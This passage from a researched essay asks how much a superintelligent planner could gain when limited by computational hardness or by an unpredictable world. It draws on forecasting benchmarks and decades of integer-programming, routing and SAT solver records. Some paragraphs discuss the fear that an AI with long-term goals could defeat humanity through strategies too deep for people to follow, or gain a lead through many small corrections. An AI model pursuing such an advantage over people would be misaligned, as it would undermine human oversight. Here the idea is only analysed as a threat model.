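Genewein and colleagues suspect that, for many problems, nobody can know how good an approximation is possible without finding it and running it. They draw on a result about data compression. Any program shorter than the shortest one that reproduces a file exactly can produce only an imperfect copy, and there is no general way to predict how imperfect. If planning is similar, we can't use theory to show that a superintelligence would stall or to guarantee good approximations. They recommend measuring performance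 first and using theory as a supplement.

Everyday experience may be misleading, however. Aaronson objects to the claim that good-enough answers are almost always available, because people rarely attempt problems they believe to be hopeless. Nobody runs a brute-force search for a 10-megabyte program that reproduces most of Wikipedia, though a practical algorithm for NP problems could find one if it exists. A list of problems that people have solved with heuristics therefore leaves out many of the hardest ones. Aaronson adds, in *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll*, that asking for an optimal solution often leads to the hard instances. A designer who pushes a schedule or a circuit to its limit may remove the slack that made it easy to plan.

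### How much room a better planner has

These replies show that the cap argument is not a proof, but the returns to better planning could still be small. Branwen concludes that anyone who argues that computational limits will constrain an AI needs a detailed analysis connecting algorithmic performance to real tasks, resources and outcomes. Anyone who predicts large gains needs the same analysis.

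The objection that practical problems are easy can also count against large gains, because people have already captured most of the value in easy problems. A superintelligence could barely shorten the 1,904,711-city tour, for example. It would also fail on problems that are too hard, so it would gain the most on those that people solve badly today but better methods could solve well. Branwen's examples show that easy problems exist, and ciphers are probably too hard. How much of planning falls between these extremes is an empirical question.

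Solver records can help settle part of this dispute because the two sides predict different results. Yampolskiy argued in a 2015 paper, which he quotes in his reply to Walsh, that if P ≠ NP, certain classes of problems will only ever have approximate solutions, and that improvements in these will come from "additional hardware resources not higher intelligence". If that is right, a new solver and an old one should perform about equally well on the same computer. If practical instances contain structure that better methods can exploit, the new solver should be far faster, its lead should usually grow with the size of the instance, and the largest solvable instances should have grown by much more than a few dozen variables. Decades of the same effort should have achieved much less on instances without that structure, such as well-designed ciphers.

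## The view that the world, more than computation, limits planners

A solver is given every distance, weight and deadline in the problem. Planners rarely have such complete information, and a third group of writers thinks this limits them more than computational hardness does. In their view, even unlimited computing power would help little where events are unpredictable, facts are missing, or existing plans are already close to the best possible.

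Suppose a street vendor must stock either umbrellas or sunglasses for tomorrow, and earns $100 if the choice suits the weather and nothing otherwise. With a 60 per cent chance of rain, the vendor can easily work out that the best plan is to stock umbrellas, which earns $60 on average. A vendor who always knew the next day's weather would earn $100 a day, but a faster computer can't help the first vendor earn any of the extra $40 unless it improves the forecast.

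### Why foresight pays less at long range

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman discuss the fear that an AI with long-term goals could defeat humanity through "three-dimensional chess", meaning strategies too deep for people to follow. They expect AI to overtake people in much technical and creative work, but doubt that it would gain a large advantage in long-range strategy. Uncertainty grows the further ahead one looks, and beyond some point even the most sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple rule. A good weather model predicts tomorrow's weather much better than the seasonal average does, but has hardly any advantage for a particular day three months away.

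Barak and Edelman imagine two competing companies, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. The human can check the advisers' proposals because each promises a measurable gain, such as more market share from selling a product at a loss. The AI executive's advantage would have to come from strategies that, like a queen sacrifice in chess, can be justified only by working through an enormous number of possible moves and replies. Barak and Edelman think the world is too unpredictable for such strategies to be worth much.

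Barak and Edelman also cite the scores of Swedish men in army entrance tests. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors about 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much as the doctors. They argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent. This is weak evidence about machines, because boards also choose executives for their contacts and track record, and the scores can't show what a mind far outside the human range would gain.

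Their argument about training is stronger. In reinforcement learning, a program tries sequences of actions and learns from the reward at the end. If each step carries a 5 per cent risk of a dead end, about 36 per cent of 20-step attempts reach the reward, but only about one 200-step attempt in 28,500 does. A chess program can return to the same position repeatedly, but nobody can rerun a merger or a war. Developers have since used reinforcement learning successfully in mathematics and programming, but there too a computer can often check the result quickly and start again.

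One reader of the essay objected that an AI needs to find only one deep strategy that works. Another pointed out that scientists also plan for the long term, while many chief executives think about the next quarter. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof. This suggests that the length of a project matters less than how soon it produces feedback, so a long project with many checkpoints might suit an AI well.

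### How much further a better forecast reaches

A simple model shows why foresight is expensive. Suppose a forecast starts with an error e, the error grows by a factor g at each step, and the forecast is useless once the error exceeds E. It stays useful for T steps, where e × g^T = E, so

T = log(E / e) / log g.

A forecast k times more precise starts with an error of e/k, which extends the useful horizon by

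log k / log g.

Suppose a supermarket chain knows current demand to within 1 per cent, its forecast error doubles every week, and the forecast is useless for ordering once the error passes 32 per cent. The forecast then lasts five weeks. Data a thousand times more precise would add about ten weeks, because ten doublings multiply the error by about a thousand. Data a million times more precise would add about 20 weeks, and the chain still couldn't plan half a year ahead.

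The same arithmetic applies to exhaustive search, but the growth rate there depends on the method, so a better method can lower it. In a chaotic system, where tiny differences soon become large, the growth rate g is a property of the system itself. A better model can remove errors that a worse one introduced, but the system will still magnify the uncertainty that remains.

How much a gain in precision extends a forecast therefore depends on g, the rate at which errors grow. If errors grew by only 1 per cent a week, a thousandfold gain in precision would extend the forecast by more than 13 years.

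### An extra day of warning

Weather forecasting offers some of the best measurements of these returns. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes an AI model that forecasts tropical cyclones three days ahead as accurately as earlier models did two days ahead. DeepMind tested it on storms from 2023 and 2024 and says the gain equals about a decade of meteorological progress. At one day per decade, it would take 40 years to make seven-day forecasts as accurate as three-day ones.

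The result also shows that the older forecasts had not reached the limit of predictability, so some of what looked like chaos was evidently a weakness in the forecasting methods. This makes the result weaker support for Barak and Edelman than it first appears. DeepMind's model works from data about 100 times coarser than traditional models use, and researchers don't yet fully understand why it does so well. Nobody can tell how much of the remaining error is irreducible until researchers either reduce it or try for a long time without success.

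An extra day of warning can also matter a great deal. Fortune (2025) reports that forecasts three to five days ahead matter most, because that is when officials order evacuations. In its first real-time test, on Hurricane Erin in 2025, Google DeepMind's model did best at 72 hours or less. A year later it did better at longer range. eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that the model forecast a possible tropical cyclone a week before Hurricane Isaias formed. Meszaros's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) reports that conventional models at first forecast that Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's pointed from the outset to the western Florida Panhandle, where the storm came ashore. DeepMind's model predicted the storm's strength less well than the US National Hurricane Center's blend of models.

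### Forecasting politics

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI can far surpass people at relatively few real-world mental tasks. In many others, they wrote, chance causes most of the remaining error, and human performance is "essentially near" the limit this sets. Their test case, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), was a prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

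The forecasting site Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero means equal performance.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
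| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935), and so is the improvement since spring. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Adding more bots didn't help. A team of all 274 scored −12.08.

A second comparison had a similar result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of accurate prediction. The best system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from them overall and ranked ahead of them on questions from prediction markets. But the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation.

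Narayanan and Kapoor predicted only that AI would not clearly surpass people at forecasting, so parity is consistent with their view. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to their essay, treats this prediction as falsified or soon to be, which is premature given these figures. The bots may have reached the same limit as people, or they may keep improving and surpass them. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, expects results from the next year or two to settle the question.

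There are some reasons to expect further progress. De Neufville (2026) writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that an AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. A bot from Preseen, a company he works with, answered one question by reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Bots still fail for mundane reasons, such as being unable to open some web pages. If they match the best people despite such faults, fixing the faults should put them ahead, unless very little predictable variation remains.

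It is uncertain how much more forecasting can improve. Scott Alexander's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) discusses a 2010 study, co-authored by Daniel Reeves, in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 per cent on sports and 6 per cent on film revenues. Alexander replies that sport is unusually hard to predict because leagues deliberately keep matches even, for example through salary caps. He makes his own rough estimates by comparing possible AI gains with past improvements in forecasting and chess. On a question that a prediction market puts at 50 per cent, he guesses that the best possible AI would on average assign the actual outcome a probability between 54 and 62 per cent.

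Even the lower figure reflects more skill than it seems to. A forecaster who rated one side at 64 per cent on every such question, and was right 64 per cent of the time, would give the true outcome an average probability of 0.64 × 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.36, or about 54 per cent. Someone using those forecasts to choose between two options would choose correctly 64 times in 100, compared with 50 by guessing.

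### Steering, looking and replanning

A planner doesn't have to foresee everything that happens, because it can act on the world as well as predict it. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson's paraphrase of the mathematician John von Neumann, that we shall predict stable processes and control unstable ones. In the supermarket example, suppose the chain counts its sales every week, again to within 1 per cent, and adjusts prices to remove any gap it finds between sales and the plan. The 1 per cent it missed doubles to 2 per cent by the next count, when the chain corrects it again. The gap stays near 2 per cent as long as the chain keeps doing this. Without corrections, it would reach 32 per cent after five weeks, and even a millionfold gain in precision would only delay that growth.

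Control works only if the planner can influence the system strongly enough, though. If price changes can undo only a share s of the gap each week, the gap grows by a factor of 2 × (1 − s), so the chain must undo at least half of it to stop the growth. Nobody has that much influence over a hurricane, so forecasters can only help move people out of its way. In a market or a war, rivals are also trying to control the outcome.

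Gathering information works when the missing facts exist and someone can reach them. The Hurricane Center uses live aircraft and satellite data to determine a storm's current structure, and the Preseen bot found its election results in published documents. Gathering information works much less well when the outcome depends on a decision that nobody has made yet. Forecasts can also change such decisions. For example, a commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggests that a prediction that colds will become rarer might persuade building owners not to install the air filters that would have made it true.

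Frequent replanning suits actions that are easy to reverse, such as rerouting a van. The Hurricane Center updates its forecasts every six hours, but individual models can change sharply from one run to the next, and Meszaros reports that its human forecasters provide continuity. A town can't start and cancel an evacuation that often. Replanning helps even less in deciding where to build a port, because the planner has to commit before most of the relevant information arrives.

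All three replies favour short cycles of acting and checking, where Barak and Edelman already expect AI to excel. They would add that people with AI tools can run the same cycles. That is a good answer if people can keep up. Otherwise, an AI could build a large lead through thousands of small corrections, without using any strategy too deep for a person to understand.

### Different tests for different limits

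The cap view and this one can both predict modest gains from a superintelligent planner, but different findings would refute them. A fast, practical method for every SAT formula would destroy the argument from hardness. Barak and Edelman could accept it and still doubt the AI executive, because the method would say nothing about next year's demand or a rival's intentions. (Uncertainty also makes planning harder in the formal sense, but that is a point about computation.)

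The view that the world limits planners would be hard to defend if AI forecasters became far more accurate than the best human teams on political questions, or if companies run by AI consistently beat companies whose human leaders had equally good AI advisers. Neither result would show that NP-hard problems are easy in practice. If AI forecasts stayed at the human level despite enormous increases in computing power, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but it would not show that solvers had stopped improving.

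Solver benchmarks therefore test the cap view much more directly than this one. They measure the gains from better methods on fully specified problems, but not how often planners face such problems.

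## How much faster integer programming and routing solvers became

Yampolskiy predicts that further gains on NP-hard problems will come from hardware rather than intelligence. This is easy to test on mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), because companies have sold MILP solvers for about half a century and a few old versions still run. Researchers can time an old solver and a new one on the same computer and the same instances, so that only the software differs.

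### How a solver skips most of the search

Suppose a potter has 25 hours and 6 kg of clay. A vase takes 6 hours and 1 kg of clay and earns $50, while a bowl takes 4 hours and 2 kg and earns $40. With x vases and y bowls, the potter wants to maximise 50x + 40y, where x and y are whole numbers and

6x + 4y ≤ 25 and x + 2y ≤ 6.

The solver first drops the whole-number requirement. This leaves a linear program (LP), called the relaxation, which computers can solve in polynomial time. Its best solution is 3.25 vases and 1.375 bowls, for $217.50. As with the suitcase, this is a limit that no whole-number plan can beat. The solver then splits the problem into two branches, one allowing at most one bowl and the other requiring at least two, which together cover every whole-number plan.

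The solver then solves the relaxation of each branch and splits again where necessary. It can stop exploring a branch if no plan fits the constraints, if the relaxation's answer is whole, or if even the fractional answer is no better than a plan it has already found. This method is called branch and bound, and each problem in the resulting tree, including the original one, is a node. For the potter, the solver needs nine nodes to prove that four vases and no bowls, for $200, is the best plan.

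Solvers have several ways to shrink the tree. One is presolve, which simplifies the problem before the search begins. Vases and bowls both take an even number of hours, so the potter can never use the 25th hour, and presolve can replace 25 with 24. That lowers the first bound to $210 and leaves five nodes.

A heuristic looks for a good plan quickly, without proving that it is the best. If it finds the four-vase plan at the start, the search needs only three nodes. The branch with at most one bowl has a bound of $206.67, and every plan earns a multiple of $10, so no plan in that branch can earn more than $200.

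A cutting plane is an extra constraint that rules out fractional answers but no whole-number ones. Adding an eighth of the hours constraint to a quarter of the clay constraint gives x + y ≤ 4.5. The potter makes a whole number of pots, so x + y can be at most 4. With this constraint added, the relaxation's best answer is the four vases, so the solver doesn't have to branch.

| Method | Nodes |
|---|---|
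| Branch and bound alone | 9 |
| With presolve | 5 |
| With presolve and a heuristic that finds the best plan | 3 |
| With presolve and a cutting plane | 1 |

A solver's running time is roughly the number of nodes it searches multiplied by the time per node. *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2017) gives the example of a supply-chain scheduling model. In 1997 the commercial solver CPLEX needed 489,870 nodes and 58 minutes to solve it. The 2007 version needed 12 nodes and 0.63 seconds, although it spent about seven times as long on each node.

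That model was simplified because the analysts couldn't get good schedules out of the full one. They had fixed some of the decisions in advance by imitating the company's own schedulers. Later solvers were fast enough to handle the full model, taking about 100 seconds, and Bixby reports that the solution was 20 per cent better.

Many of the ideas behind these gains were old. Ralph Gomory published his cutting planes between 1958 and 1960, but commercial solvers still relied mainly on plain branch and bound until 1998, when CPLEX's developers implemented the backlog of theoretical ideas. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* (Huang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2007 experiment in which Bixby and Rothberg switched off one family of cuts at a time. Removing one of Gomory's families, the oldest, hurt performance the most. Some of the measured progress therefore came from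 putting existing ideas to use, which can't be repeated once those ideas are in the solvers.

### Twenty years of solvers on one computer

The most careful measurement is in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, by Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022). They ran commercial solvers from about 2001 and from 2020 on the same eight-core desktop computer. For each instance, they compared the fastest solver from each generation, since a user with several solvers would want the best result. Most of the instances came from MIPLIB, a public library of MILP problems that companies and universities have contributed since 1992.

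Both generations of solvers could solve 105 of the 339 MILP instances within 24 hours, and the newer solvers were about 50 times faster on these on average. They were about nine times faster on the 56 linear programs that both generations could solve. These figures are slightly adjusted geometric means, which keep a few very large speedups from dominating the average. For example, the geometric mean of a 10-fold gain and a 1,000-fold gain is 100, while the ordinary average is 505.

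Koch and colleagues estimated the contribution of hardware by running the same old code on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on the modern machine, which was about 20 times faster. Hardware and software together therefore made LP about 180 times faster and MILP about 1,000 times faster. Over 20 years, the MILP speed-up works out to about 22 per cent a year from software and about 16 per cent a year from hardware.

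Some of the 50-fold gain attributed to software came from parallel hardware, because the newer solvers could use all eight cores while the old MILP solvers could use only one. The software still had to change to use the extra cores.

The speedup also varied enormously between instances. For the instance mas76, the number of nodes fell only from 467,454 to 192,719, and hardware and software together made solving it 57 times faster. For neos-1171737, the number of nodes fell from 28,354 to one, and the solution time dropped from 32 hours to 2.67 seconds, more than 43,000 times faster. Solving an instance without branching is still uncommon, though the new solvers did so for 25 of the 339 instances, compared with two for the old solvers.

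The 50-fold figure leaves out every instance that the old solvers couldn't solve. No old solver could finish 149 of the 240 instances in MIPLIB 2017's benchmark set within 24 hours, even on the modern computer. The new solvers took a geometric mean of 104 seconds on these and solved 123 of them in under ten minutes. (The paper gives the number as 156 in one place, but 149 matches its figure of 62 per cent.)

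Faster computers would have helped the old solvers little. In the whole study, those solvers took between two and 24 hours on only 14 instances, so twelve times as much computing let them solve only 14 more. Koch and colleagues conclude that extra speed mostly shortens the time needed for instances that were already solvable, while better algorithms make new instances solvable, which is nearly the opposite of what Yampolskiy predicted.

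### One set of timings, many speed-ups

When a solver reaches the time limit before finishing, its solution time is unknown, so researchers have to assign one to include the run in an average. They usually use the limit itself, but some multiply it by 10 or 100 as a penalty. Koch and colleagues applied these rules to their own results on the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark set.

| Time limit | An unfinished run counts as | Apparent speed-up |
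|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 37 |
| 1 hour | 10 hours | 226 |
| 1 hour | 100 hours | 1,374 |
| 24 hours | 24 hours | 335 |
| 24 hours | 240 hours | 1,647 |
| 24 hours | 2,400 hours | 8,125 |

Suppose the new solver takes 100 seconds on an instance that the old one can't finish within the time limit. The instance counts as a 36-fold gain with a one-hour limit and an 864-fold gain with a 24-hour limit. Counting the unfinished run as ten times the 24-hour limit raises the gain to 8,640-fold. None of these figures measures how long the old solver would have needed. Koch and colleagues therefore report the 50-fold gain separately from the 149 newly solvable instances.

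Koch and colleagues summarise three earlier studies that compared versions of CPLEX on MILP: Bixby and colleagues (2004), Lodi (2010), and Achterberg and Wunderling (2013).

| Study | Versions compared | Models | Average speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bixby and colleagues | 1997 and 2002 | 758 | 12 |
| Lodi | 1991 and 2007 | 1,734 | 67.9 |
| Achterberg and Wunderling | 2002 and 2012 | 2,928 | 4.7 |

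The first figure works out to a speedup of 64 per cent a year, and the last to 17 per cent a year. The faster period includes 1998, when developers built the backlog of unused theory into the software.

Lodi also counted how many of 1,852 models each version could solve in 30,000 seconds (a little over eight hours). The share rose from 15.0 to 67.1 per cent on the same hardware. This share is easier to interpret than a speed-up because it doesn't require making up a solution time for models that a version failed to solve, although it still depends on the time limit.

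Bixby's slides show a 29,530-fold speed-up where Lodi found 67.9-fold, though both compare the same versions of CPLEX under the same time limit. Bixby used a library of 1,852 models, and his figure is the product of the speed-ups from each version to the next. If every step had used the same models and the same rule for unfinished runs, this product of geometric means would equal the direct comparison, so the models or the rule must have changed between steps. For example, if each step leaves out the models that neither version can solve, a larger share of those left have only just become solvable, and such models tend to show the largest gains.

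Bixby, who helped create both CPLEX and its rival Gurobi, multiplies the version-to-version gains through 2016 and gets a 1.3-million-fold speedup since 1991. He estimates that current software on a 1991 computer would be about 300 times faster than 1991 software on a current computer. Lodi's figure would not support such a confident choice of new software over new hardware. Multiplying the gains may reflect users' experience, since each release did help them that much on the models they were then struggling with, but it is a poor estimate of how much faster a typical model became.

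### Where the 43,000-fold gain comes from

The best-known figure for algorithmic progress is a 43,000-fold speedup, popularised by a US federal report that Cook quotes on his applied mathematics blog. According to the report, the optimisation researcher Martin Grötschel observed that a production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Of this 43-million-fold speedup, the report attributes a factor of about 1,000 to faster processors and about 43,000 to better algorithms.

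The 43,000 comes from timings of a single model with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. Bixby reports that the 1988 version of CPLEX, run on a 2 GHz Pentium 4 in 2002, took 29.8 days to solve it. The 1997 version took 1.5 hours and the 2003 version 59.1 seconds. The figure of 82 years comes from multiplying 29.8 days by 1,000 to account for slower processors.

The 2003 version solved the large production-planning model about 90 times faster than the 1997 version did, but one model can't show the average speedup. Koch and colleagues report a mean speedup of 2.3-fold from 1997 to 2001 across 677 linear programs.

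The model is also a linear program, with no whole-number requirement, so it isn't NP-hard. Theorists have known since 1979 that linear programs can be solved in polynomial time. The 43,000-fold gain is good evidence that software can improve enormously, but not direct evidence about whether NP-hardness limits a planner. The MILP results are better evidence to cite against the hardness argument.

### Which instances get into the comparison

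The choice of instances can favour the new solvers. According to slides by Koch and colleagues, an instance could enter the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark set only if at least one solver available then could finish it within four hours. The set could therefore include problems too hard for every 2001 solver, but hardly any that were still out of reach in 2017. Koch and colleagues also left out 12 instances that the 2020 solvers couldn't finish in six hours. The 149 newly solvable instances show that progress was real and broad, but the 62 per cent figure is not an estimate for hard planning problems in general.

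Solver companies competed fiercely in public rankings, especially until 2018, and tuned their software to do well on MIPLIB instances. Koch and colleagues think this tuning may also have made their own estimate of progress too high.

Other benchmark choices understate progress. People tend to build models that current solvers can handle, so a library collected in any year contains few problems that only later solvers could make practical. A short time limit also lowers the average speed-up, while excluding easy instances raises it.

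Luck also affects the results. In *When Solvers Get Moody*, Adegbindin, Dietrich and colleagues (2026) ran the solver SCIP 100 times on one instance, changing only the random seed. Most runs finished in well under a minute, but 11 hit the four-hour limit. Any study that selects instances because the old version was slow on them will therefore include some on which it was merely unlucky, and almost any other solver would look faster on those. In the 2004 CPLEX study, the average gain was 12-fold overall but 528-fold on models that had taken more than 27 hours, and this effect probably inflates the second figure.

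Linear programming shows a similar pattern, and luck can't explain it because Bixby grouped models by size rather than by past running time. Between 1997 and 2001, solvers became 2.3 times faster on average, but more than 20 times faster on models with over 500,000 constraints. Larger gains on larger models are what we would expect from methods that reduce how quickly running time grows with model size.

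Older collections are a useful check because their editors chose the instances before most of the progress happened. Despite substantial effort, five instances in the 2003 edition of MIPLIB were still unsolved when Koch and colleagues did their study. For one of them, t1717, researchers had used 103,680 processor cores just to find better solutions.

Another, dano3mip, has only 552 yes-or-no decisions. The task is to connect 24 points in a network, with two links into each point and two out, so that the busiest link carries as little traffic as possible. The relaxation proves that the busiest link must carry at least 576.2 units, and the best design in MIPLIB's change log has 664.0. Judging by the relaxation alone, the true optimum could be up to 13 per cent below that. Solvers routinely handle models with thousands of times as many variables, so size is evidently a poor guide to difficulty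 here.

Progress on the remaining instances may also become harder. Koch and colleagues write that each new algorithmic idea helps with a smaller share of instances than earlier ideas did, although solvers were still improving significantly with every release.

### Travelling salesman records

The travelling salesman problem (TSP) has the longest record of any problem in this field. In 1954 George Dantzig, Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson found a tour of 49 American cities and proved by hand that it was the shortest. (Bixby gives the number as 42, because the three left out seven cities that lay along the road between two others.) They used a linear relaxation and added constraints to rule out its invalid solutions, which was the origin of the cutting-plane method.

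Later teams refined that approach and combined it with branching. The largest solved instance grew to 318 cities in 1980, 2,392 in 1987 and 7,397 in 1994. Subsequent records took a great deal of computing.

| Year | Cities | Processor time |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 15,112 | 22.6 years |
| 2004 | 24,978 | 84.8 years |
| 2006 | 85,900 | 136 years |

The processor times are totals across many machines running at once, and the machines differed, so the three rows aren't directly comparable. The 85,900 "cities" were positions that a laser had to visit on a computer chip. In 2025 William Cook, who was on the team behind these three records, and his colleagues proved that they had found the shortest walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea. That tour has slightly fewer stops than the chip problem, but its distances came from real roads and paths.

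Faster hardware can't account for the growth from 49 cities to 85,900. If the number of steps doubled with each added city, as in the worst case, a computer a trillion times faster than the mathematicians of 1954 would have added only 40 cities.

A record TSP solution doesn't show that every routing problem with tens of thousands of stops can be solved. A record needs only one success, on an instance the team chose, and the TSP has received decades of specialised work. Practical routing problems usually add constraints such as delivery times or limited cargo space. MIRPLib, a library of problems in which ships must keep ports supplied, noted in 2018 that four of its instances were unsolved in MIPLIB. The best commercial solvers found far worse solutions to them than purpose-built programs did. Much of the gain in routing has come from methods that exploit the details of one kind of problem,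 and a general planner would have to find or reinvent such methods for each new kind.

### Solvers since 2020

Commercial solvers have kept improving, though more slowly by their makers' own figures. Bixby's slides show each Gurobi release between versions 1.0 and 7.0 running 1.3 to 2.5 times as fast as the last. Gurobi's *Global MINLP Optimality, Plus More Performance Improvements* gives an average MILP speed-up of 13.1 per cent for version 12.0 over the previous version. Its *More Speed, More Ways to Solve* gives 8.2 per cent for version 13.0, released in November 2025 (Gurobi, 2025), or 15.9 per cent on hard models.

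Bixby put Gurobi's total speedup by version 7.0, in 2016, at 43-fold. The company has since claimed 92-fold, measured from version 1.1. If the two figures are comparable, which is uncertain because the company's test models change, the releases after 2016 have only slightly more than doubled the solver's speed. Gurobi (2026) announced version 14.0 in November 2026 and says the new version can solve some problems that could not be solved before.

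A single solver can now solve most of the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports that COPT, a solver launched in 2019, finished 191 of the 240 instances within ten minutes at default settings. The best solvers of 2001 could finish at most 91 of them in a day.

Linear programming (LP) has changed more, because solvers have begun to use graphics processors (GPUs). In 2020, none of the leading solvers did. The two standard LP methods depend on solving large systems of equations, which is hard to divide among thousands of small cores. A newer method called PDLP mainly multiplies the constraint matrix by vectors repeatedly, which GPUs do well. According to *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025), the first GPU version appeared in November 2023, and four other solvers adopted the method within about five months. Lu, Peng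 and Yang (2025), in *cuPDLPx*, then made it another 7 to 8 times faster on relaxations of MIPLIB instances.

GPU methods aren't always faster. *On the Relationships among GPU-Accelerated First-Order Methods for Solving Linear Programming* (2025) tested several of them on 18 large relaxations with a five-hour limit. The best one solved 17, while Gurobi solved 14. It took 3 seconds on an instance that took Gurobi 31 minutes, but 3.6 hours on another that Gurobi solved in 7 minutes.

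The effect on MILP is probably smaller. Solving the relaxation faster cuts the time per node but not the number of nodes, and Bixby estimated that slow linear programs were the obstacle in only about 2 per cent of MILP models.

MIPLIB also classifies its 1,065 instances as easy if a standard solver can finish them within an hour, hard if they take longer or need special methods, and open if nobody has proved a solution optimal. It publishes lists of names rather than totals, but the number of open instances can be estimated from file sizes. The full list takes up 20.9 KB, and the list of open instances shrank from 6.4 KB in November 2018 to 4.3 KB in January 2026. If open instances have names of average length, their number fell from about 325 to about 220, which left roughly a fifth of the collection open.

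Some open instances may be easier than their status suggests. Adegbindin and colleagues ran SCIP 100 times on one of them, neos-5045105-creuse. Two runs proved optimality, one of them in just over two minutes, and the other 98 failed to do so within four hours.

AI systems have also started to make progress on the list. In *Autoresearch in Mixed-Integer Linear and Nonlinear Programming*, Gu, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents up to 12 hours on each of 60 open instances, using a desktop-class computer. The agents wrote and tested their own search programs, and for 31 instances they beat the best known solution or found the first known solution. They didn't prove these solutions optimal, so the instances stayed open. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra proved optimality for three open instances in 11 to 34 minutes each. According to Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra solves mathematical optimization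 challenges* (2026), one of the three solutions had been found in 2019 with 11 hours of conventional computing, and the agent proved it optimal in 20 minutes.

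## How much faster SAT solvers became, and why

SAT solvers are a good second test of whether smarter algorithms help on hard problems. Researchers have entered them in regular public competitions since 2002, and theorists have tried harder to explain their success than that of any other kind of solver. Much of the improvement since the mid-1990s comes from having solvers learn something from every dead end.

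### Learning from a dead end

Suppose a conference organiser has six yes-or-no decisions: whether to invite a keynote speaker (K), serve a buffet (B), print the programme in colour (C), hold the keynote in the morning (M), use the projector for it (P) and use the large room for it (R). A morning keynote needs the projector, but another session has the projector all morning. An afternoon keynote needs the large room, but another session has the room all afternoon. The sponsor wants a buffet or a colour programme. As clauses, these rules are:

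1. not K or not M or P
2. not K or not M or not P
3. not K or M or R
4. not K or M or not R
5. B or C

The standard method in the early 1990s was backtracking search. The solver sets one variable at a time, and after each choice it looks for clauses that can now be made true in only one way. Say it sets K, B, C and M to true, in that order. Clause 1 then forces P to be true, which makes clause 2 false. The solver goes back to its last choice and makes M false, but clause 3 then forces R to be true, which makes clause 4 false. So it changes C and hits the same two dead ends, then changes B and hits them again. It drops the keynote by making K false only after six dead ends, although the buffet and the colour printing had nothing to do with the conflict. With 20 irrelevant choices, each free to be true or false, there would be more than two million dead ends.

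With conflict-driven clause learning, the solver also works out which choices caused the first dead end. Clauses 1 and 2 differ only in P, and P can't be both true and false, so together they imply a new clause, (not K or not M). Combining two clauses like this is called resolution. The solver adds the new clause to the formula, which immediately rules out every assignment with a morning keynote, 16 of the 64.

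The solver then jumps back past C and B to the point just after it set K, because the learned clause applies there and forces M to be false. Clause 3 then makes R true, which violates clause 4. Resolving clauses 3 and 4 gives (not K or M), and resolving that with the learned clause gives (not K). After two dead ends, the solver has ruled out the keynote, and with it half of all assignments. Even twenty irrelevant choices would not have added more dead ends.

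João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah introduced clause learning in a solver called Grasp in 1996. In 2001 the solver Chaff made clause learning much faster by using a data structure that lets the program ignore most clauses after each choice and a rule for branching on variables involved in recent contradictions.

Later solvers also simplify the formula before searching. One technique removes a variable by replacing the clauses that contain it with everything resolution can derive from them, as long as the formula doesn't grow. In the example, removing P turns clauses 1 and 2 into (not K or not M), and removing R turns clauses 3 and 4 into (not K or M). Removing M then leaves (not K), without any search. Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2024), in *30 Years of Faster and Faster SAT Solving*, call this technique the most effective preprocessing available.

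The computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote solvers of several generations in a uniform style, so comparing them helps separate the effect of clause learning from that of better programming. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran them on 200 formulas with a limit of 15 minutes each. On a 2019 computer, Knuth's backtracking solver solved 4 formulas and his clause-learning solver solved 98. With preprocessing, they solved 45 and 104.

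### Old and new solvers on two computers

Knuth's programs were a side comparison to the main experiment, which tested new solvers on an old computer against old solvers on a new one. The old computer was a 1999 Pentium III running at 467 MHz, and the new one was a 2019 server with a 2.6 GHz Xeon processor. Each solver had 900 seconds per formula and was limited to 512 MB of memory because computers of the older generation rarely had more.

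The 200 formulas came from an existing collection that mixed industrial, random and hand-made problems. Fichte and colleagues had first tried formulas from a 1992–93 challenge, but a modern solver solved almost all of them in under a second. They rejected many recent competition formulas because these were too large to run on the old machine.

| Solver | Year | Solved on 1999 computer | Solved on 2019 computer |
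|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 |
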